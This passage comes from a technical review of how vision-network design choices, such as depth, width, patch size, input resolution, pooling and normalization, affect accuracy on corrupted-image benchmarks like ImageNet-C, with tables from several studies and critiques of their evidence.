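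A few families in the benchmark change depth and width separately. ResNet-50, 101 and 152 have the same basic width and differ in depth, while Swin-S, B and L have the same number of layers and differ in width. The effective robustness below uses the line through the 24 networks:

| Network | What grows | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
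| ResNet-50 | Depth | 80.1 | 46.4 | −5.7 |
| ResNet-101 | Depth | 81.9 | 55.4 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Depth | 82.6 | 55.1 | −2.7 |
| Swin-S | Width | 83.1 | 60.4 | +1.5 |
| Swin-B | Width | 84.7 | 65.0 | +2.0 |
| Swin-L | Width | 85.8 | 67.3 | +1.5 |

Widening Swin improves corrupted accuracy about as much as expected from the gain in clean accuracy. Depth has no consistent effect. The large jump from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 may come partly from different training recipes, and going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 improves clean accuracy but not corrupted accuracy. The Swin networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with those of the ResNets.

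### Every small network in one search space

Published networks of different sizes often differ in their training recipes too. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* avoids this problem by using the 6,466 distinct networks of NAS-Bench-201. Each was trained for 200 epochs with only random flips and crops, so none could benefit from an augmentation that resembles the test corruptions.

The researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to 32-by-32-pixel images from 10 and 100 classes, respectively. They also included networks trained on a shrunken, 120-class version of ImageNet, but tested those only on clean images and adversarial attacks, so the dataset has no ImageNet-C results.

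The size of a network in this collection depends on the operations used in the six connections of its repeated building block. Each 3×3 convolution adds nine units, each 1×1 convolution adds one, and pooling or a plain connection adds none, so the total ranges from 0 to 54. Larger networks generally classified corrupted images more accurately. Size mattered more for accuracy on corrupted images than for accuracy under adversarial attack, and mean corrupted accuracy also followed clean accuracy more closely than adversarial accuracy did.

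A search experiment gives a sense of how closely. The researchers ran four standard algorithms that look for the most accurate network on clean CIFAR-10 images while testing at most 300 candidates. They then checked the winners on CIFAR-10-C:

| How the algorithm chose the network | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 94.65 | 56.90 |
| Regularized evolution | 94.53 | 56.21 |
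| Random search | 94.22 | 55.60 |
| BANANAS | 94.21 | 55.52 |
| Best of all 6,466 on each measure | 94.68 | 58.55 |

A network chosen by clean accuracy alone therefore has corrupted accuracy about 1.7 to 3 points lower than the best network available. Clean accuracy is a good guide, but design also makes some difference.

Extra size doesn't explain the last few points of corrupted accuracy. The network with the best mean corrupted accuracy is slightly smaller than the one with the best clean accuracy. They differ in two of their six connections. The more robust network lacks one 3×3 convolution, which removes nine units of parameters, and has a 3×3 convolution where the other has a 1×1, which adds eight.

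The average also hides large differences between corruptions. Separate rankings of all the networks for each corruption, at the middle severity, were mostly uncorrelated. Averaging over 15 corruptions probably cancels many of these differences, which would explain why mean corrupted accuracy still follows clean accuracy.

The dataset provides limited evidence about depth, and only for adversarial attacks. Among 408 networks of identical size, each with two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, mean adversarial accuracy ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the top 20 placed the two convolutions one after the other instead of side by side, which makes the block deeper. The researchers hypothesize that stacking convolutions may improve robustness.

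Because the overall layout is fixed, depth varies only inside the block. A 3×3 kernel also covers a much larger share of a 32-pixel image than of a 224-pixel one, so the effects of blur and noise may not carry over to ImageNet-C.

### Wider and deeper vision transformers

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers on full-size images. It reports scores for 1,000 designs from each of three AutoFormer supernets (Tiny, Small and Base) on eight test sets, including ImageNet-C. All designs from one supernet share its weights.

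They measured association with Kendall's τ, the share of all pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Attribute | τ with clean accuracy | τ with ImageNet-C accuracy | τ with accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension (width) | Plot only | Plot only | 0.65, other attributes held nearly fixed |
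| Depth | Plot only | Plot only | 0.19 |
| MLP ratio | Plot only | Plot only | 0.09 |
| Number of attention heads | Plot only | Plot only | 0.07 |
| Parameter count | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Number of operations | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The MLP ratio is the width of each layer's small two-layer network relative to the embedding dimension. The correlation of 0.65 for embedding dimension comes from a subset of the Small designs with 13 layers and nearly constant values for the other attributes. The correlations for depth, MLP ratio and heads come from the whole collection, where all the attributes vary at once. Comparing 0.65 with 0.19 therefore exaggerates the difference, although embedding dimension generally has the strongest correlation in the whole collection too. A separate test of depth at a fixed embedding dimension also found only a weak relationship.

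The best published evidence on ImageNet-C concerns parameter count, which predicts accuracy on clean images better than accuracy on corrupted ones. Among networks from the same supernet, parameter count correlates with ImageNet-C accuracy at τ = 0.27, which means that the larger of two networks is more accurate about 63% of the time. On clean images, the larger network is more accurate about 73% of the time.

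Under the standard formula for partial rank correlation, size correlates positively with ImageNet-C accuracy after controlling for clean accuracy only if the τ between clean and ImageNet-C accuracy is below about 0.58. That threshold is the τ between size and ImageNet-C accuracy (0.27) divided by the τ between size and clean accuracy (0.46). Ho and colleagues describe the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy as generally not very high, but they show the ImageNet-C values only in a plot, so the sign of the remaining correlation is uncertain.

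The link is weak partly because the networks are so similar. Clean accuracy varies by only 1.1 points among the Tiny designs, 2.3 among the Small and 0.6 among the Base, so chance differences can easily reorder them. Average accuracy on the shifted sets varies more, by 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points respectively. On ImageNet-C, the gap between the best and worst designs widens as the corruptions become more severe, so design may matter most on the images where networks fail most often.

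The narrow range of depths also limits the finding about depth. The Tiny and Small designs have 12 to 14 layers and the Base designs 14 to 16, while the Small designs' embedding dimension ranges from 320 to 448. With six heads and an MLP ratio of 3.5, increasing the width from 320 to 448 adds about 73% to a layer's weights, whereas going from 12 to 14 layers adds only 17% to the total. One would therefore expect a small effect of depth even if width and depth were equally useful per parameter.

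A second concern is that the designs share weights. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that designs taken from a supernet perform about as well as the same designs trained alone. But if sharing hurt narrow designs more than wide ones, embedding dimension would look more important than it is. Most Small designs with an embedding dimension of 320 fall into a separate, lower-scoring group, which could be due to either their width or weight sharing.

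Ho and colleagues partly addressed this by training a few networks individually on 100 ImageNet classes and testing them on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R:

| Network | Change | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 87.5 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | Embedding dimension 840 instead of 768 | 98.6 | 48.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 layers instead of 12 | 115.9 | 37.8 |
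| ViT-B/32 | Wider MLP | 101.7 | 42.6 |
| Swin-T | None | 28.3 | 46.2 |
| Swin-T | Embedding dimension 128 instead of 96 | 49.9 | 48.3 |
| Swin-S | Twice the layers of Swin-T | 49.6 | 47.8 |

Extra width helped the vision transformer, and extra depth hurt it. But a gain of almost seven points from a 9% wider embedding is surprisingly large, and the paper gives one figure per network with no measure of variation between training runs. It also reports the same figure, 48.28%, for both the widened ViT and the widened Swin, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

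The Swin rows are the fairest comparison of depth and width because both larger versions have about 50 million parameters. The wider one is 0.5 points better, a small difference for single training runs. Artistic renditions are also a different kind of shift from noise or blur.

### Adding depth and width to a model-zoo regression

These experiments suggest entering depth and width separately. A transformer or convolutional network with $D$ layers of width $W$ has roughly $D W^2$ weights, apart from a constant, so

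$$\log_2 P \approx \text{constant} + \log_2 D + 2\log_2 W$$

where $P$ is the parameter count. Doubling the width therefore adds twice as many doublings of size as doubling the depth. To compare the two attributes at equal cost in parameters, divide the width coefficient by two. If width has a coefficient of 0.10 logits per doubling and depth has 0.06, depth gives the larger gain per parameter, even though its coefficient is smaller.

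Layer counts are comparable only within a family, so the regression needs family fixed effects. A family helps separate the effects of depth and width only if its members change them in different proportions. If depth and width always grow together, the family's data can reveal an effect of size but not how much of it comes from each.

Researchers can also use the controlled collections to check whether differences in training explain the model zoo's results. Suppose a zoo regression gives width a large positive coefficient after adjusting for clean accuracy. Running the same regression on the 3,000 AutoFormer designs, whose per-corruption scores Ho and colleagues have released, would test whether the effect remains when the networks share their training. If it disappears, a likely explanation is that the wider networks in the zoo had better training recipes, although the narrower range of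 widths in AutoFormer could also hide a real effect.

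## Hierarchy, patch size, resolution, pooling and normalization

Two vision transformers with the same depth and width can still differ in patch size, input resolution and the scaling of their pixels. Two ResNets can differ in how they shrink their feature maps and how they normalize them. From their matched pairs of timm models under Gaussian noise, and from some training runs of their own, Kim and colleagues reported four patterns in these finer attributes. Networks lost less ground to noise if they had:

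- larger stem kernels, which in a vision transformer means larger patches
- smaller inputs, such as 224 pixels instead of 384
- average pooling instead of max pooling
- supervised training instead of CLIP training, among vision transformers

The evidence on patch size, resolution and CLIP training comes from published timm checkpoints, which vary in all three. The pooling result comes only from ResNets that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on five datasets of 7,000 to 16,000 images each (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars). They trained each network five times without noise and tested it with noise half as strong as in their ImageNet tests. These runs control for the training recipe, but networks trained on so few images may behave differently from those in a model zoo.

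### Stem kernels and patch size

The theoretical case for large stem kernels is the same averaging argument as for token mixers with a wide reach. A filter that averages a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels has $k^2$ weights of $1/k^2$ each, so independent pixel noise of variance $\sigma^2$ leaves the filter with variance

$$\sigma^2 \cdot k^2 \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

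Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches would therefore cut the noise energy to a quarter. Kim and colleagues prove that the $1/k^2$ rate also holds for any filter whose response to a pattern of spatial frequency $r$ stays below $(1+\beta k r)^{-1-\delta}$ for some positive $\beta$ and $\delta$. This condition requires the filter to suppress fine detail more strongly as the filter gets larger.

They checked this condition on plain averaging and Gaussian filters, but not on trained stems. The patch embedding of ViT-B/16 has 768 learned filters, which need not be smooth averages. The theorem also describes only the noise. Averaging over a larger square erases more of the picture as well, so less noise after the stem need not mean better recognition.

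The pretrained transformers don't show the benefit in accuracy. Larger patches look better by rank difference, but the 16-pixel version classifies more noisy images correctly in all seven pairs in the main comparison, and in five more pairs of CLIP transformers. One AugReg transformer, the base size with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 224-pixel input, comes in three patch sizes:

| Patch size | Patches per image | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
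|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 784 | 85.80 | 73.50 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 196 | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.3 |
| 32 | 49 | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.4 |

Models with the smallest patches have the highest accuracy on noisy images and the smallest drop in accuracy, probably because later layers can also average out noise. If the first attention layer averages four neighbouring 16-pixel patches, the noise variance falls to $\sigma^2/(4 \cdot 256)$, the same as for one 32-pixel patch.

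The ResNet-50 experiments fit the theory better. As the stem kernel grew, accuracy under noise rose and the errors fell roughly quadratically. These results may differ from the transformer results because the layers after a ResNet's stem use small 3×3 kernels and so average less. Tang and colleagues varied kernel size throughout their supernets and found no clear effect on corrupted images. For a model zoo, the evidence supports recording patch size but gives no reason to expect larger patches to lower corruption error.

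### Input resolution

The main comparison by Kim and colleagues contains 12 pairs of supervised transformers that differ in input resolution. One model in each pair takes 224- or 256-pixel images and the other takes 384-pixel images. In all 12 pairs, the 384-pixel model is more accurate on clean images but loses more points to noise. These effects nearly cancel on noisy images, where the lower-resolution model is more accurate in nine pairs but has a median lead of only 0.3 points across all 12.

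In two pairs, lower resolution does much better under noise. The tiny AugReg transformer scores 40.3% at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384, and the base-size transformer with the original recipe scores 60.9% and 54.9%. Higher resolution does better under noise in three pairs, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Lower resolution therefore predicts a smaller drop in accuracy fairly reliably, but it only weakly predicts accuracy under noise.

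The theory behind this pattern is that shrinking an image is another kind of averaging. Smoothing a noisy 384-pixel image before reducing it to 224 pixels lowers the noise variance per pixel to about $(224/384)^2 = 0.34$ of its original value. This happens only if the noise is in the image before the resize, as it would be with a noisy camera.

If noise is added after resizing, both networks receive equally noisy pixels, and the 384-pixel network has 2.9 times as many to average over. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the smaller input to do better. Anyone testing resolution should therefore report how the images were resized and whether the noise was added before or after.

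### Average and max pooling

Suppose each of the $k$ values in a pooling window has independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Average pooling replaces the window with its mean, so the error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/k$. Max pooling has a positive bias because noise increases the largest value in the window on average.

For a 3×3 window in a flat region, where all nine clean values are equal, the mean squared errors in units of $\sigma^2$ are:

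| Operation | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0 | 0.11 |
| Keeping one fixed value | 0 | 1.00 |
| Max pooling | 1.49 | 2.56 |

The squared bias is 2.21, or 86% of max pooling's error. The error is highest in flat regions. If one clean value is far above the rest, noise rarely changes which value is largest, and the error falls to 1.00.

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction by replacing max pooling with average pooling in the stems of three ResNets. The table gives the resulting change in test accuracy, in points. They published clean accuracies for two of the networks.

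| Dataset | ResNet-50, noisy | ResNet-50-D, noisy | ResNet-101-D, noisy | ResNet-50-D, clean | ResNet-101-D, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | +7.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Caltech-101 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Aircraft | +15.8 | +13.3 | +10.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Birds | +0.7 | +5.1 | +3.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Cars | +9.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

Average pooling helps under noise in all 15 comparisons but often lowers clean accuracy slightly. The smallest gains are within the variation between runs, whose standard deviation is one to three points for most of these networks. This is still the best-supported of the four patterns, at least for ResNets under Gaussian noise, because it is consistent across datasets. Replacing the other downsampling steps with averaging added little.

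In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues compared four published ResNet-50 variants. The T and D variants, which downsample with average pooling, beat the C and S variants, which skip pixels. Kim and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to this difference, but the results only partly support that. C and D have the same stem and differ only in downsampling, and D leads by 1 to 4 points on four datasets and by 13 on cars. C and S downsample in the same way, but S has a stem twice as wide and scores 8 to 21 points lower. Stem width therefore appears to matter more than pooling in this experiment. However, Kim and colleagues report only accuracy on noisy images for these variants, so S may be a weaker network on these datasets even without noise.

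### CLIP transformers and input constants

Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Supervised vision transformers commonly use the "Inception" constants, with a standard deviation of 0.5. CLIP models use OpenAI's constants, with standard deviations of about 0.27, 0.26 and 0.28.

Kim and colleagues compared eight ViT-B/16 checkpoints, four supervised and four pretrained by CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under noise, all four CLIP checkpoints fell in rank, by 74 to 158 places, and all four supervised ones rose. The two groups' accuracies under noise overlap far more than their rank changes, with the CLIP checkpoints scoring 67.1% to 71.2% and the supervised ones 60.9% to 74.5%. The largest drop in accuracy, 20.9 points, was in a supervised checkpoint trained with the original recipe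 and the Inception normalization constants.

Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its input constants and offer a sensitivity bound as the explanation. Suppose that changing the normalized input by some distance can change the network's output by at most $L$ times that distance. Noise $\eta$ on the pixels becomes $\eta/\sigma$ after normalization, where $\sigma$ now stands for the channel's standard deviation constant. The output can then change by at most

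$$\frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\lVert\eta\rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three constants. With the same $L$, the bound for CLIP is $0.5/0.2613 = 1.91$ times the bound for a network with Inception constants.

To test this, they fine-tuned CLIP and other pretrained transformers on the five small datasets with different constants. These are the test accuracies for OpenAI's original CLIP weights:

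| Dataset | Clean, OpenAI constants (%) | Clean, Inception constants (%) | Noisy, OpenAI constants (%) | Noisy, Inception constants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.9 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 91.7 | 95.4 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Aircraft | 61.9 | 73.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 |
| Birds | 81.8 | 83.3 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Cars | 85.3 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 80.2 |

On pets, the Inception constants improved noisy accuracy for all six CLIP checkpoints, by 6.5 to 21.6 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest of these gains. The ImageNet constants, which have the smallest standard deviations of the three sets (about 0.22), gave the lowest noisy accuracy for all six. The order of the three sets fits the theory.

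The theory nevertheless explains less than the factor of 1.91 suggests. Dividing by a smaller constant magnifies the image and the noise equally, so a network trained from scratch could learn first-layer weights that are smaller by the same factor and compute the same function, apart from a constant offset. The bound is also a worst case that assumes the same $L$ for both networks. When two supervised AugReg transformers were fine-tuned on pets with all three sets of constants, their results under noise varied by at most 1.3 points, although their bounds changed by the same factors.

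Changing the constants also changes the starting point for fine-tuning, because the pretrained CLIP weights receive inputs with about half the contrast. This may explain part of the gain, since clean accuracy also rose, by 11.5 points on aircraft. Even with the Inception constants, OpenAI's CLIP weights reach 77.3% on noisy pets, compared with 89.2% and 92.6% for the AugReg transformers.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the pretrained weights as the cause by transplanting parts of a supervised transformer into CLIP. Transplanting one block at a time raised accuracy on pets under noise from 58.4% to at most 60.8%, and the best single weight matrix raised it to 63.8%. However, a transplanted block can badly damage the network that receives it (clean accuracy fell as low as 40.7%), so a failed transplant is weak evidence about the original weights. The comparison row lists 70.2% for the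 Inception constants, but the main results give that figure for OpenAI's constants.

In the eight-checkpoint comparison, the normalization constants differ only between checkpoints with and without CLIP pretraining, so a regression on such a sample can't separate their effects. A study that finds CLIP transformers weak under noise should not attribute this to architecture.

### Blur, weather and correlated noise

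The results for kernels, resolution and pooling all depend on noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. If the errors of any two pixels have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ pixels has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Going from a 16-pixel patch ($n = 256$) to a 32-pixel patch ($n = 1{,}024$) cuts the variance of the averaged noise by 75% if the noise is independent across pixels, but by only 21% if the correlation between pixels is 0.01. If the correlation is 1, averaging does not reduce the noise, and max pooling is no worse than average pooling.

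Averaging over a patch does little to reduce weather and brightness corruptions, because they change large areas in similar ways. If fog lightens every pixel in a patch by the same amount, the average lightens by that amount, whatever the patch size. Blur adds no random error for the stem to average away, so more smoothing can only remove detail.

Noise in the first feature map is also correlated, because a ResNet's 7×7 stem filter moves two pixels at a time and neighbouring outputs share most of their input pixels. This correlation slightly weakens the pooling result even for Gaussian noise.

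Kim and colleagues extend part of the theory to two other kinds of independent noise. Under Poisson noise, which corresponds to ImageNet-C's shot noise, the variance depends on brightness but still falls as $1/k^2$ in a smooth area. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which resembles impulse noise, average pooling has a bias of $q(\tfrac12 - \bar x)$, where $q$ is the share of replaced pixels and $\bar x$ the true brightness. With 10% of the pixels replaced and a brightness of 0.8, the average is 0.03 too dark. These results are derived mathematically, and all the paper's accuracy tests use Gaussian noise. The bound for input constants applies to any change in the pixels, but it doesn't estimate how much a given corruption lowers accuracy.

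Results in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) suggest that the low-pass argument leaves out much of what helps vision transformers. ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 trained with extra images had almost the same clean accuracy (81.4% and 81.2%), but the transformer scored 58.9% on ImageNet-C and the ResNet 52.0%. The transformer's advantage was larger on corruptions such as zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. If the advantage came mainly from averaging out noise within 16-pixel patches, it would more likely be larger on Gaussian noise.

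### Hierarchical and plain transformers

Liu and colleagues scored several constant-resolution transformers and several versions of Swin. The table pairs networks with similar parameter counts and the same type of training, and lower mCE is better. XCiT is a constant-resolution transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of image positions.

| Training | Constant resolution | Clean (%) | mCE (%) | Hierarchical | Clean (%) | mCE (%) |
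|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | XCiT-S (45 million) | 82.4 | 49.9 | Swin-S (47 million) | 83.2 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet-1k | XCiT-M (80 million) | 82.6 | 49.5 | Swin-B (84 million) | 83.4 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet-21k first | ViT-B (83 million) | 84.6 | 42.5 | Swin-B (84 million) | 85.1 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial | ViT-B (83 million) | 73.4 | 63.4 | Swin-B (84 million) | 76.8 | 60.7 |

In the first three pairs, the constant-resolution network has a lower mCE despite slightly lower clean accuracy. The gap is about five points for XCiT and one for ViT-B. In the adversarial pair, Swin has the lower mCE, but it is also 3.4 points more accurate on clean images. The table omits the weakly trained ViT-B that used only ImageNet-1k.

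XCiT's lead over Swin can't be attributed to constant resolution, because its attention and convolutional stem also differ from Swin's. The two models pretrained on ImageNet-21k are the most closely matched pair, and the one-point difference between them is too small to mean much.

In other comparisons, the hierarchical and non-hierarchical models also differ in training data or size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad et al., 2024) reported a much larger gap at base size, with an mCE of 42.3 for ViT-B and 65.0 for Swin-B, and attributed ViT-B's result to possible ImageNet-21k pretraining. Its mCE uses a ResNet-50 baseline instead of AlexNet, so the values are not on the same scale as those in the table. At small size, Swin-S has a lower mCE than ViT-S (63.0 against 79.3), but it has over twice as many parameters. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*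 (2021), Swin-L had the lowest mCE of 20 pretrained models, and the paper suggests its shifted windows as the reason. Swin-L's size (197 million parameters) is at least as plausible an explanation, and the score covers only severities 2 and 5.

Hierarchical networks also differ widely. Small versions of Swin, ConvNeXt, VMamba and MambaVision, all hierarchical, range from 50.5 to 63.0 in the results of Malik and colleagues. VMamba and MambaVision use state-space layers, which MambaVision combines with attention. In *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022), the second generation of the Pyramid Vision Transformer beat the large first-generation model by 14 points of mCE. Both generations are hierarchical, but the second has overlapping patches and adds convolutions inside its layers.

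None of these comparisons changes the hierarchy alone. The multiscale convolutional networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich found to be robust to noise don't isolate its effect either, since they maintain coarse and fine features in parallel. In a regression, a binary variable for hierarchy would mostly reflect other differences between the hierarchical and non-hierarchical model families.

### Batch, group and layer normalization

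Corruption shifts a network's features, so the per-channel means and standard deviations that batch normalization saved during training no longer match them. Instance normalization computes these statistics from the test image for each channel, and group normalization computes them for each group of channels.

Suppose a channel has a saved mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, so a feature of 3 normalizes to $(3-1)/2 = 1$. If a loss of contrast halves every distance from the mean, the 3 becomes a 2, and batch normalization maps it to $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Instance normalization divides by the image's new standard deviation of 1, so it still returns 1.

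The most direct evidence on ImageNet-C comes from *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), which compares ResNets trained with each type of normalization layer. Group normalization gave 35.1% accuracy with ResNet-18 and 43.6% with ResNet-50, compared with 33.7% and 40.2% for batch normalization. Instance normalization had the lowest accuracy. But on CIFAR-10-C it beat ordinary batch normalization, reaching 83.2% against 74.0% with ResNet-50. Instance normalization discards each channel's overall strength, which probably hurts accuracy more when there are 1,000 classes to tell apart, though the researchers did not test this.

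Gains of 1.4 and 3.4 points would be hard to detect in a model zoo, where good recipes for one ResNet-50 differ by about three points. Much of batch normalization's disadvantage also comes from its outdated statistics, not from the weights trained with it. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) changed only the normalization layer and found batch normalization far behind the group and instance versions on CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing its statistics on the corrupted images moved it ahead of both. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the group and instance versions were already less accurate on clean images, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

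Removing normalization can help or hurt, depending on the corruption. In *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022), a WideResNet, an all-convolutional network and a ResNeXt trained without data augmentation did better on CIFAR-10-C with no normalization than with batch, layer or instance normalization. But in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020), a VGG-16 without normalization did better on noise and worse on fog and contrast. Instance normalization did especially well on contrast, as expected from the example above.

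*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) also reports that the effect of batch normalization on CIFAR-10-C varied widely by corruption category. Outside the noise category, the differences were about as large as the random error. An average over all 15 corruptions could hide opposite effects like those in the VGG-16.

Layer normalization matters most when comparing models in a zoo, because transformers and ConvNeXt use it and older CNNs do not. None of these studies trained the same ImageNet architecture once with batch normalization and once with layer normalization. The nearest test is a side experiment by Kim and colleagues, who trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-1k with and without the extra layer normalization that CLIP transformers have before the first block. The extra layer raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the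 network's five best guesses, from 93.8% to 94.1% on clean images and from 69.0% to 76.1% under Gaussian noise. The gain under noise is large for a single layer, but it comes from one pair of networks and one type of noise.
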